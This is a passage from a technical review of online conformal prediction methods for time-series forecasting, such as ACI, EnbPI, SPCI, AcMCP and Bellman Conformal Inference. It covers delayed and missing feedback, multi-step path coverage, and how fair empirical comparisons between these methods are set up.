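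El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a different version, which runs h interleaved copies of ACI. For forecasts seven days ahead, there is one copy for each day of the week, and a miss on a Monday changes only the interval for the following Monday. Each copy receives its outcome before its next forecast, so the original proof applies to it. But the copies' excess misses add up to about 250 for twelve-step forecasts.

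The difference also appears for the website whose traffic tripled on 1 December. With one-step forecasts and a moving window of 334 scores, ACI's intervals missed the actual traffic for 13 days. With seven-day forecasts, they missed for 19 days when ACI used a single level and for 33 days when it used seven copies. Intervals with a fixed level missed for 39 days.

The effect of a delay depends on how long the errors stay dependent. El Halabi and Brandt simulated the interleaved version with delays of 1 to 40 steps. With independent errors, the delay made no difference. With AR(1) errors of the same variance and a coefficient of 0.99, the Winkler score at a delay of one step was about 2.3, compared with 4.15 for independent errors, although coverage was only 83% to 86%. This advantage disappeared as the delay approached the time over which the correlation falls to 37%, which is about 100 steps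 for a coefficient of 0.99 and 20 for 0.95. The best step size, chosen in hindsight, also fell sharply around that point, because a large step size mostly adds noise when the correlation fades before the outcomes arrive.

For errors with clustered volatility, scaling the interval by the current volatility generally helped at short delays. It became harmful once the delay approached the length of time that volatility persists, because the interval's width then suited a different day from the one being forecast.

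### One horizon or the whole path

The guarantees so far apply to each horizon separately. A retailer who orders stock for a year may need all 12 monthly outcomes to lie inside their intervals. If each interval has 90% coverage and the misses are independent, all 12 outcomes lie inside with probability 0.9^12, or 28%. For Gaussian errors and symmetric intervals, this probability is between 28% and 90%, however the errors are correlated.

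The Bonferroni correction guarantees path coverage under any dependence between horizons. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the 12 miss probabilities, so each interval may miss with probability 0.1/12, or 0.83%. For Gaussian errors, the resulting 99.17% intervals are 60% wider than 90% intervals. Split conformal prediction then needs at least 119 calibration scores per horizon, instead of nine, to give a finite threshold.

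The same sum applies to long-run frequencies, so 12 runs of ACI with α = 0.0083 would keep the long-run share of paths with a miss at or below 10%. But at γ = 0.005, two consecutive misses starting from the target level would make the next interval infinite.

If misses are independent across horizons, the Bonferroni intervals cover 90.4% of paths, so they are only slightly wider than necessary. When forecast errors overlap, the intervals tend to miss together, and the excess width is larger. Calibrating a single score for the whole path, such as the largest error after dividing each horizon's error by its typical size, avoids this excess width.

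*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* applies the Bonferroni correction to more than 3,000 monthly sales series. It pools the errors of many series at each horizon. This requires exchangeability between series, but not between months within a series. The method reached its 90% coverage target for whole 12-month paths.

A forecaster who needs coverage only at each horizon separately can accept lower coverage further ahead. Hallberg Szabadváry forecast hourly electricity demand up to five hours ahead. With a 90% coverage target for every hour, the average interval width grew from 0.54 for the first hour to 1.71 for the fifth. Lowering the fifth hour's target to 70% reduced its width to 1.01.

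### Batches in EnbPI and separate models in SPCI

Because EnbPI updates its residuals only after every s outcomes, all s intervals in a batch have the same width. A shared width suits one-step forecasts whose outcomes arrive late, but not forecasts made for increasingly distant times. For a Gaussian random walk with s = 4, a shared width that covers 90% of outcomes on average covers 99% one step ahead and only 81% four steps ahead. If the residuals come from one-step forecasts, coverage four steps ahead is 59%. Keeping a separate list of residuals for each horizon fixes this.

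Xu and Xie's multi-step version of SPCI fits a separate forecasting model and a separate quantile model for each horizon. SPCI's asymptotic theorem does not cover this version. Wang and Hyndman tested it with a small quantile forest that used the ten latest known errors at each horizon. On daily electricity demand and monthly restaurant spending in the Australian state of Victoria, its intervals were narrow but covered too few outcomes at every horizon. On the spending data, the shortfall was worst at long horizons. One likely reason is that the latest known errors are poor predictors of the next one, so the forest fits noise.

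### Modelling the correlation of multi-step errors

Wang and Hyndman first extend conformal PID control to several horizons. Their method, MPID, gives each horizon its own threshold and its own delayed corrections. For forecasts h steps ahead, the delay adds h/n to the bound on the miss rate at each end of the interval after n outcomes, under the usual conditions on the integral part. The two ends have separate thresholds, so their terms add. With 12-step forecasts and 1,000 outcomes, delay adds 2.4 percentage points to the bound on lost coverage.

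Their main method, autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction (AcMCP), changes only the scorecaster, the part that predicts the next score. It averages two predictions of the h-step error:

- a moving-average model with h − 1 lags, fitted to past h-step errors,
- a regression of the h-step error on the shorter-horizon errors from the same day, with predicted values in place of those not yet known.

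As with any scorecaster, poor predictions do not weaken the coverage bound, but these two models can use very little of the correlation between errors. A moving-average model with h − 1 lags has no correlation at lag h, and the newest known error is h steps old, so the model predicts its own mean. The regression then receives only such means as inputs. The scorecaster can therefore do little more than correct a forecast that is consistently too high or too low.

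The experiments are consistent with this. On a simulated linear series with a well-fitted model, the intervals with and without AcMCP's scorecaster mostly overlapped. On the electricity data, AcMCP's intervals were 19% narrower than MPID's three days ahead and 22% narrower seven days ahead. MPID used an off-the-shelf scorecaster, which may have added noise, so the correlation may not explain the difference in width.

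Wang and Hyndman also compared AcMCP with multi-step ACI after tuning ACI's step size on the test data to make its one-step local coverage as steady as AcMCP's. They replaced infinite interval ends with the largest past error. This replacement affected between 12% and 89% of ACI's intervals, depending on the series and horizon.

| Series and horizon | ACI: coverage | AcMCP: coverage | ACI: mean and median width | AcMCP: mean and median width |
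|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 3 steps | 90.0% | 90.0% | 5.32, 5.23 | 4.86, 4.84 |
| Electricity, 7 days | 90.2% | 89.8% | 50.8, 35.8 | 47.5, 48.0 |
| Restaurant spending, 6 months | 91.6% | 90.9% | 135, 126 | 178, 179 |
| Restaurant spending, 11 months | 85.7% | 88.7% | 164, 159 | 234, 221 |

On the simulated series, ideal three-step intervals would be 4.24 wide, so AcMCP's were 15% too wide and ACI's were 25% too wide. On electricity, ACI's typical interval was much narrower than AcMCP's, but a few very wide ones raised its mean. AcMCP covered restaurant spending better at 11 months ahead, but its intervals were more than 40% wider on average. The test period had only about 130 outcomes at that horizon, or 12 non-overlapping spans of 11 months, so the difference is weak evidence that AcMCP has better coverage there.

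### Planning widths over several steps

*Bellman Conformal Inference* (BCI; Yang et al., 2024) issues only one-step intervals, but uses multi-step forecasts to choose each one as part of a plan for the next three steps.

1. Take the forecasting model's own intervals for the next three steps at every possible level.
2. Use the last 100 outcomes to estimate how often an interval at each level misses.
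3. Choose levels that minimise the expected total width plus λ times the share of planned misses above α. Later levels may depend on whether earlier intervals in the plan miss.
4. Issue the first interval and discard the rest of the plan. Raise λ by γ(1 − α) after a miss or lower it by γα after a hit, and plan again.

With α = 0.1, one miss in three steps puts the share of misses 0.233 above the target, which adds a penalty of 0.233λ. Each further miss adds 0.333λ. The method finds the best plan by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step.

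BCI achieves coverage by updating λ, as ACI does by updating the level. It outputs the whole real line when λ reaches a maximum and an empty set when λ falls to zero or below. If γ is a tenth of that maximum, the miss rate over any K consecutive steps is within 11/K of α, or 1.1 percentage points for 1,000 steps. This holds even if the multi-step forecasts are poor.

On daily Google searches for "deep learning", BCI's intervals averaged 4.79 wide, compared with 6.35 for ACI and 7.94 for conformal PID control. ACI's average leaves out the 2.8% of its intervals that were infinite. All three methods missed between 10% and 11% of outcomes. Yang and colleagues used the full dataset to tune BCI and PID control so that their local coverage varied about as much as ACI's.

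The gain depended on the forecasting model. The neural network's own intervals for the search data had the wrong coverage at most levels, which left room for improvement. For share price volatility, a GARCH model already gave nearly correct intervals, and ACI's finite intervals were the shortest on average. Planning further ahead narrowed the intervals only slightly, and with plans of seven to nine steps, as many as 5% or 6% of intervals were infinite on some series. Much of the benefit may therefore come from weighing width against misses rather than from looking far ahead.

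### Outcomes that are only sometimes observed

Some outcomes never arrive. If ACI skips the updates for these, its bound still holds for the observed outcomes but not for the missing ones. For example, if a weather sensor tends to fail in storms, when forecasts are worst, coverage can be 90% on the observed outcomes but much lower over all outcomes.

If each outcome is observed at random with a known probability p, dividing the correction by p makes the updates right on average. If outcomes are observed on one day in five on average, each correction is five times as large, which makes the threshold noisier. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) develops versions of quantile tracking and ACI for outcomes observed with some probability at each step. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds prior knowledge about the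 threshold and keeps long-run coverage and low regret.

In other applications, the interval determines which outcomes the forecaster sees. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, give the example of a search system that returns a set of documents. A user can point out the right document only if the set contains it. The system can still detect a miss, which is all the feedback quantile tracking needs. ACI also needs past scores, and its calibration set would lack the largest ones, those of the missed documents. Ge and colleagues assume independent data from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) removes that assumption.

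A forecaster can sometimes choose which outcomes to request. The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) requests about a T^(−1/3) share of the outcomes over T steps and loses coverage of the same order. Ignoring constants, it would request 100 outcomes in 1,000 steps and lose 10 percentage points of coverage, or request 10,000 in a million and lose 1 point. If the requested outcomes arrive late, the method runs interleaved copies of itself, and its regret bound grows with the cube root of the delay. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers forecasters who can track only a limited number of pending outcomes and must give up on the rest.

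## Comparisons on simulated and real series

Xu and Xie report better results for EnbPI and SPCI than for ACI, while Zaffran and colleagues, who built AgACI from ACI, favour ACI. The two groups use different forecasting models and amounts of data, and they treat infinite intervals differently, so both conclusions can be right. Several studies from 2026 compare the methods under more similar conditions.

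### Solar, wind and electricity data

In their work on EnbPI, Xu and Xie compared it with ACI on the hourly solar radiation data from Atlanta, with a 90% coverage target. When they trained on 10% of the data, EnbPI covered 87.8% of outcomes and ACI 84.2%. ACI caught up as the training share grew. One likely reason for EnbPI's higher coverage with little training data is that it needs no separate calibration set.

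ACI's shortfall is too large for the original algorithm. If the test covered the rest of the year, coverage of 84.2% means more than 450 excess misses. With γ = 0.005 and infinite intervals allowed, ACI can have at most 21 excess misses. The tested version therefore probably clipped its level or used a step size below 0.0003.

In their paper on SPCI, Xu and Xie tested it on wind, electricity and solar series. On the wind data, SPCI's intervals had an average width of 2.65, compared with 6.38 for EnbPI and 9.34 for ACI. SPCI's narrower intervals suggest that the errors were highly predictable.

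When Lee, Xu and Xie later tested KOWCPI, ACI's intervals were again wider than EnbPI's on wind and solar data, but narrower on electricity data. Which of the two methods gives narrower intervals therefore depends on the series, even when the same group runs the tests.

### Simulated series with correlated noise

Zaffran and colleagues simulated outcomes as a fixed nonlinear function of six random inputs, one of them irrelevant, plus noise. The inputs were independent over time, so all the temporal dependence came from the noise, which followed an ARMA(1,1) process. This process adds a multiple of the previous shock to an AR(1) model. The two coefficients were equal, with values between 0.1 and 0.99, and the noise variance was always 10. Each of the 500 series had 200 observations for the initial fit and 100 for testing. All methods used random forests and aimed for 90% coverage.

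As the correlation grew, EnbPI's intervals became narrower and its coverage fell. Split conformal prediction with a moving window kept its coverage only for coefficients below 0.9. ACI with γ = 0.05 reached the target at every coefficient, while ACI with γ = 0.01 fell short when the coefficient was 0.99. AgACI always covered at least 89.8% and had the smallest median width among the methods that reached the target.

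EnbPI did better when the dependence was weaker or the noise smaller. It reached the target coverage with the narrowest intervals of any method when the noise was a moving average, whose dependence lasts only one step. The version of EnbPI centred on the mean forecast did the same for coefficients up to 0.95 when the noise variance was 1 instead of 10.

ACI's good coverage is partly due to its update rule, which with γ = 0.05 guarantees at least 88% coverage over 100 forecasts, whatever the data. Width is more informative, but infinite intervals complicate the comparison. At a coefficient of 0.99, 6.2% of ACI's intervals were infinite with γ = 0.05, compared with 0.04% with γ = 0.01. Only 18% of the infinite intervals with γ = 0.05 came at steps where the version with the smaller γ missed. Most were therefore unnecessary, but they barely affect the median width.

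### French electricity prices

Zaffran and colleagues also forecast the hourly prices set by daily auction in the French electricity market. Before noon each day, they predicted all 24 prices for the following day from the forecast consumption, the day of the week, and the prices one day and one week earlier. They fitted a separate random forest for each hour of the day and tested the intervals on prices from 2019.

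ACI and split conformal prediction used a sliding window of three years, with the older half for training and the newer half for calibration. Prices had reached 800 euros per megawatt-hour in autumn 2016 but averaged about 40 in 2019. Thresholds based on the more turbulent years were therefore too high for 2019. Split conformal prediction and EnbPI both covered too many outcomes.

ACI gave the narrowest intervals with correct coverage, with both γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05. Because many intervals contained the observed value, ACI raised its working miscoverage level, which narrowed later intervals. AgACI covered slightly too much and gave slightly wider intervals than ACI with a good step size. Here ACI narrowed intervals that were too wide, whereas in the simulations it had mainly prevented undercoverage.

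Average results are a poor guide to how a method performs on a difficult day. On 25 January 2019, prices were far from the forecasts. Most methods' intervals contained the actual prices until about 5 p.m., but EnbPI's began to miss them at 11 a.m.

### Why the verdicts differ

These comparisons call for caution because each group tested its own method in conditions where that method's main idea helps. EnbPI, which saves training data, had its clearest lead when data were scarce, and ACI, which corrects persistent misses, did best with persistent noise. The same caution applies to SPCI's simulations, the tests of DtACI against AgACI and MVP, and most experiments with conformal PID control.

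The methods also used different forecasts. Zaffran and colleagues refitted the forecasting model at every step for ACI but not for EnbPI, which is designed to work without refitting. Refitting alone substantially improved split conformal prediction, and more so when the noise was strongly correlated. Their results therefore do not separate the benefit of ACI's update from the benefit of refitting. Zaffran and colleagues make a similar criticism of Xu and Xie's early experiments, which compared EnbPI's moving window with split conformal prediction that never updated its scores.

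Splitting the data randomly into training and calibration sets places some training observations after the calibration points they help to predict. In the simulations, this made the intervals of online split conformal prediction clearly narrower and slightly reduced their coverage. The 2021 version of EnbPI also had worse coverage than the version centred on the mean forecast.

The ranking of methods can depend on how interval widths are summarized. ACI with γ = 0.05 and AgACI look efficient by median width, but less so by mean width when each infinite endpoint is replaced by the largest error in the test.

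### A benchmark on monthly sales

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* compares eight methods on its monthly sales series, which come from several countries and industries. Automatically selected ARIMA models, which combine autoregressive and moving-average terms with differencing, forecast the next 12 months. All methods use their default settings.

ACI, AcMCP, the ARIMA model's own Gaussian intervals, and split conformal prediction with separate errors for each horizon all reached the 90% coverage target. EnbPI and SPCI fell short, SPCI by more.

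Split conformal prediction, the Gaussian intervals and ACI had the best Winkler scores. Their ranks did not differ significantly at first. On a larger set of series, split conformal prediction came first, the Gaussian intervals second and ACI third. These tests compare ranks, so they do not measure how large the differences are, and with enough series even a tiny advantage becomes statistically significant.

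ACI has little opportunity to help in this setting. Ten years of monthly data contain only 120 outcomes, and ACI can't use the outcome of a 12-month forecast to adjust its intervals until a year after the forecast is made. EnbPI is also at a disadvantage because its bootstrap draws single points, and an ARIMA model needs consecutive observations.

The two families used different ARIMA libraries, which could also have affected the results. But the Gaussian intervals came from the same library as EnbPI and SPCI and still reached the target, so poor forecasts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The reported coverage is averaged over the 12 horizons, so overcoverage one month ahead can offset undercoverage a year ahead.

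### Updating the model as well as the threshold

Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026) studied the effect of refitting in *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*. They combined two linear regressions with three rules for the threshold. One regression weights all past data equally, while the other gives older data exponentially less weight and has an effective memory of about 111 observations. The benchmark is full conformal prediction with the same exponential weights, recomputed from the whole history.

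The table shows coverage and, in brackets, average width on four real series with a 90% target. Widths are in the units of each series.

| Regression and threshold | Electricity transfers | Household appliances | Bicycle rentals | Air pollution in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conformal, weighted | 89.7% (0.521) | 91.5% (280.5) | 86.7% (3,192) | 91.5% (148.1) |
| Equal weights, ordinary quantile | 87.0% (0.594) | 92.0% (355.8) | 74.0% (3,640) | 88.3% (191.4) |
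| Equal weights, weighted quantile | 89.1% (0.606) | 90.6% (308.7) | 83.6% (4,078) | 89.9% (195.9) |
| Forgetting, weighted quantile | 89.3% (0.509) | 91.1% (286.4) | 86.2% (3,190) | 90.0% (148.2) |
| Forgetting, quantile tracking | 89.9% (0.515) | 92.9% (364.1) | 77.3% (2,512) | 89.4% (148.1) |

With the same weighted quantile, giving older observations less weight in the regression produced narrower intervals on every series, with similar or better coverage. The benefit was even larger on simulated data with two change points. Weighting only the scores gave 89.1% coverage and an average width of 7.13, while weighting the regression as well gave 90.3% coverage and an average width of 4.20. On independent data, weighting the regression did almost no harm.

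Chrétien and colleagues conclude that the differences between the methods come from whether the model discounts old data, not from how the quantile is computed. On the bicycle data, however, the quantile computation made a difference. With the same regression, quantile tracking covered 77.3% of outcomes and the weighted quantile 86.2%. Over fewer than 600 forecasts, quantile tracking had about 75 more misses than its target allowed. Each of these excess misses raised the threshold by 0.01 standard deviations of the outcomes, for a total rise of only 0.75 standard deviations. With a step five times as large, about 15 excess misses would have produced the same rise.

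The coverage of the benchmark, full conformal prediction, is also uncertain. The method is so slow that Chrétien and colleagues ran it only at every twentieth step, which leaves about 30 forecasts on the bicycle data. Its coverage there was 86.7%, consistent with 26 of 30 intervals containing the true value, and the standard error is about 6 percentage points. On the electricity data it took 149 milliseconds per forecast, compared with 0.07 for the weighted quantile and 0.01 for quantile tracking.

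The study includes neither ACI nor EnbPI, but it shows how much a comparison can depend on refitting. If only one method gets an updated model, the difference in results may have little to do with the methods' conformal steps.

### How much data a verdict needs

Li and Zhu ran both families on the French electricity prices and on series of electricity load, temperature and wind power. They combined six methods, including ACI, AgACI and EnbPI, with three neural networks that forecast one step ahead from past values alone. The target coverage was 95%, and they tested on the last tenth of each series.

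After every outcome, their procedure lists the methods that could still be the narrowest with sufficient coverage. It removes a method in either of two cases:

- the data establish that its coverage is too low,
- a narrower method has certified coverage, meaning that the data establish its coverage to be at least 95%.

With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the list always contains the best method, however often the user checks it. This holds for any data.

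EnbPI did well by this standard. On the French prices with one of the networks, EnbPI and split conformal prediction were the first methods with certified coverage, and EnbPI's intervals were narrower. On wind power with two of the networks, no method had certified coverage until near the end of the test. Split conformal prediction, which had the widest intervals, left the list once EnbPI's coverage was certified. Conformalized quantile regression often left the list despite high coverage because its intervals were too wide.

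However, certification favours methods that cover more than the target. In simulations of 3,000 forecasts, a method with exactly 95% coverage was certified in only 0.1% of runs. After 1,500 forecasts, the average margin of error was 2.3 percentage points, so a method needed roughly 97% coverage to be certified. ACI steers its coverage towards 95%, so it will seldom be certified. EnbPI's early certification suggests that it covered too much, not that its coverage was more accurate.

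The two studies of French prices also differed in their forecasting tasks. Zaffran and colleagues forecast a day ahead, with consumption among the inputs, while Li and Zhu forecast the next hour from past prices. Li and Zhu replaced ACI's infinite intervals with intervals based on the largest recent error, which removes ACI's long-run guarantee. For EnbPI, they used the quantile centre from the 2021 conference paper and used the networks' error on the training data to decide when to stop training, which encourages overfitting.

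### What moves the width of the intervals

Opoku and Banahene designed their corrected study of spectral weighting to remove such differences. All ten methods received the same forecasts, and tuning used only the first quarter of each real series. The real series were hourly electricity use, hourly temperature and the absolute daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. They used three forecasting models for each series, which gave nine combinations.

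When both methods were tuned equally thoroughly, the drift-aware spectral method never produced clearly narrower intervals than ACI. The average widths differed by at most 0.4% on the electricity and temperature series, but the spectral intervals were 7% to 12% wider on share returns.

The forecasting model mattered far more. When ridge regression replaced a forecast that repeated the previous day's temperature, the average width of ACI's intervals fell from 10.43 to 2.62 degrees, while coverage stayed at 90.0%. With good forecasts, adapting the level was sometimes unnecessary. On electricity use, with either ridge regression or gradient-boosted trees, split conformal prediction with a moving window had a slightly better Winkler score than ACI.

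A moving window covered only 74.9% of share returns in 2022, a turbulent year, when the previous day's value was used as the forecast. ACI covered 85.7% with a clipped level and 88.0% without clipping. Over the whole test period, clipping reduced ACI's coverage from 90.2% to 88.8%.

In the simulations, a method with fixed exponential weights had the best Winkler score in 14 of 24 comparisons, and clipped ACI had the best score in three. In 10 of those 14, however, the lead over the next method was smaller than the standard error of the winning score.

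Opoku and Banahene also measured how much individual evaluation choices change the results. The table gives the range of each effect over the real series. The first row gives the effect of the centring error behind their withdrawn results, and the other rows give the effects of changes to ACI with a clipped level.

| Change | Change in average width | Change in coverage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre the intervals on a different forecast | −41.3% to −27.9% | +0.3 to +7.0 |
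| Use γ = 0.015 instead of the tuned value | −2.3% to +10.3% | −0.6 to +1.1 |
| Stop adding new calibration scores | −26.8% to −0.1% | −10.2 to +0.1 |
| Halve the calibration window | −0.1% to +3.1% | −0.2 to +0.5 |
| Double the calibration window | −2.9% to +0.7% | −0.3 to +0.2 |
| Include the "+ 1" in the quantile | −0.3% to +1.4% | 0.0 to +0.4 |

Many published differences between methods are no larger than the effect of an untuned step size. When a method stops updating its scores, its intervals become narrower mainly at the expense of coverage. For split conformal prediction with a fixed level, this reduced coverage by as much as 25.7 percentage points. Almost any updating rule can therefore look good when compared with a method that never updates its scores.

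### Misses hidden by an average

One of Opoku and Banahene's simulations alternates between two regimes that differ in frequency and noise level. With γ = 0.015 and the previous value as the forecast, ACI covered 89.95% of outcomes, almost exactly the target, but coverage was 98.4% in one regime and 81.2% in the other.

With γ = 0.05, coverage in the two regimes was 93.7% and 85.7%. The average Winkler score also improved from 4.39 to 4.01. One could not have told from overall coverage that the smaller step size was worse.

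### Measures for a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives all methods the same forecasts and the same schedule for refitting the model. If a method such as EnbPI requires its own ensemble, the other methods should also run on that ensemble's forecasts. Each method's settings should be tuned on the same earlier data, by the same criterion and with a similar number of attempts.

Coverage and width should be judged together, since either is easy to improve at the expense of the other. The Winkler score combines them by taking the interval's width and, if the outcome falls outside, adding 2/α times its distance from the nearer end. For a 90% interval (α = 0.1) from 958 to 1,042 megawatts, the score is 84 if demand falls inside. If demand is 1,052, ten megawatts above the interval, the score is 84 + 20 × 10 = 284.

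A study should also report how many intervals were infinite and how it treated them. This treatment can also affect tuning. Opoku and Banahene's criterion ruled out every step size that produced an infinite interval in the tuning period. It selected γ = 0.01 for ACI without clipping and γ = 0.05 with clipping on the temperature series, with the previous day's value as the forecast.

A study should also report local coverage, for example in the worst week, by hour of the day or by level of volatility, and compare it with what chance would produce. Even if misses were independent with a probability of 10%, coverage in the worst of 50 to 100 weeks of hourly data would be about 84%. ACI's coverage in its worst week was higher than this on electricity, at 87% to 88%. On temperature it ranged from 78% to 85%, depending on the forecasting model.

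The margin of error for a difference between methods also needs to allow for dependence over time. Opoku and Banahene use a paired block bootstrap, which computes the difference between two methods at every step, resamples whole weeks of these differences 2,000 times, and records how much the average difference varies. Resampling single hours would treat neighbouring differences as independent and usually make the margin too small.

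The block length can change the result of a close comparison. When the blocks were 30 days long instead of a week, a few ties in the Winkler score became advantages of at most 1.4% for the spectral method. Using longer blocks also leaves fewer blocks to resample. Bootstrapping one series, with any block length, cannot show how the methods would rank on another.
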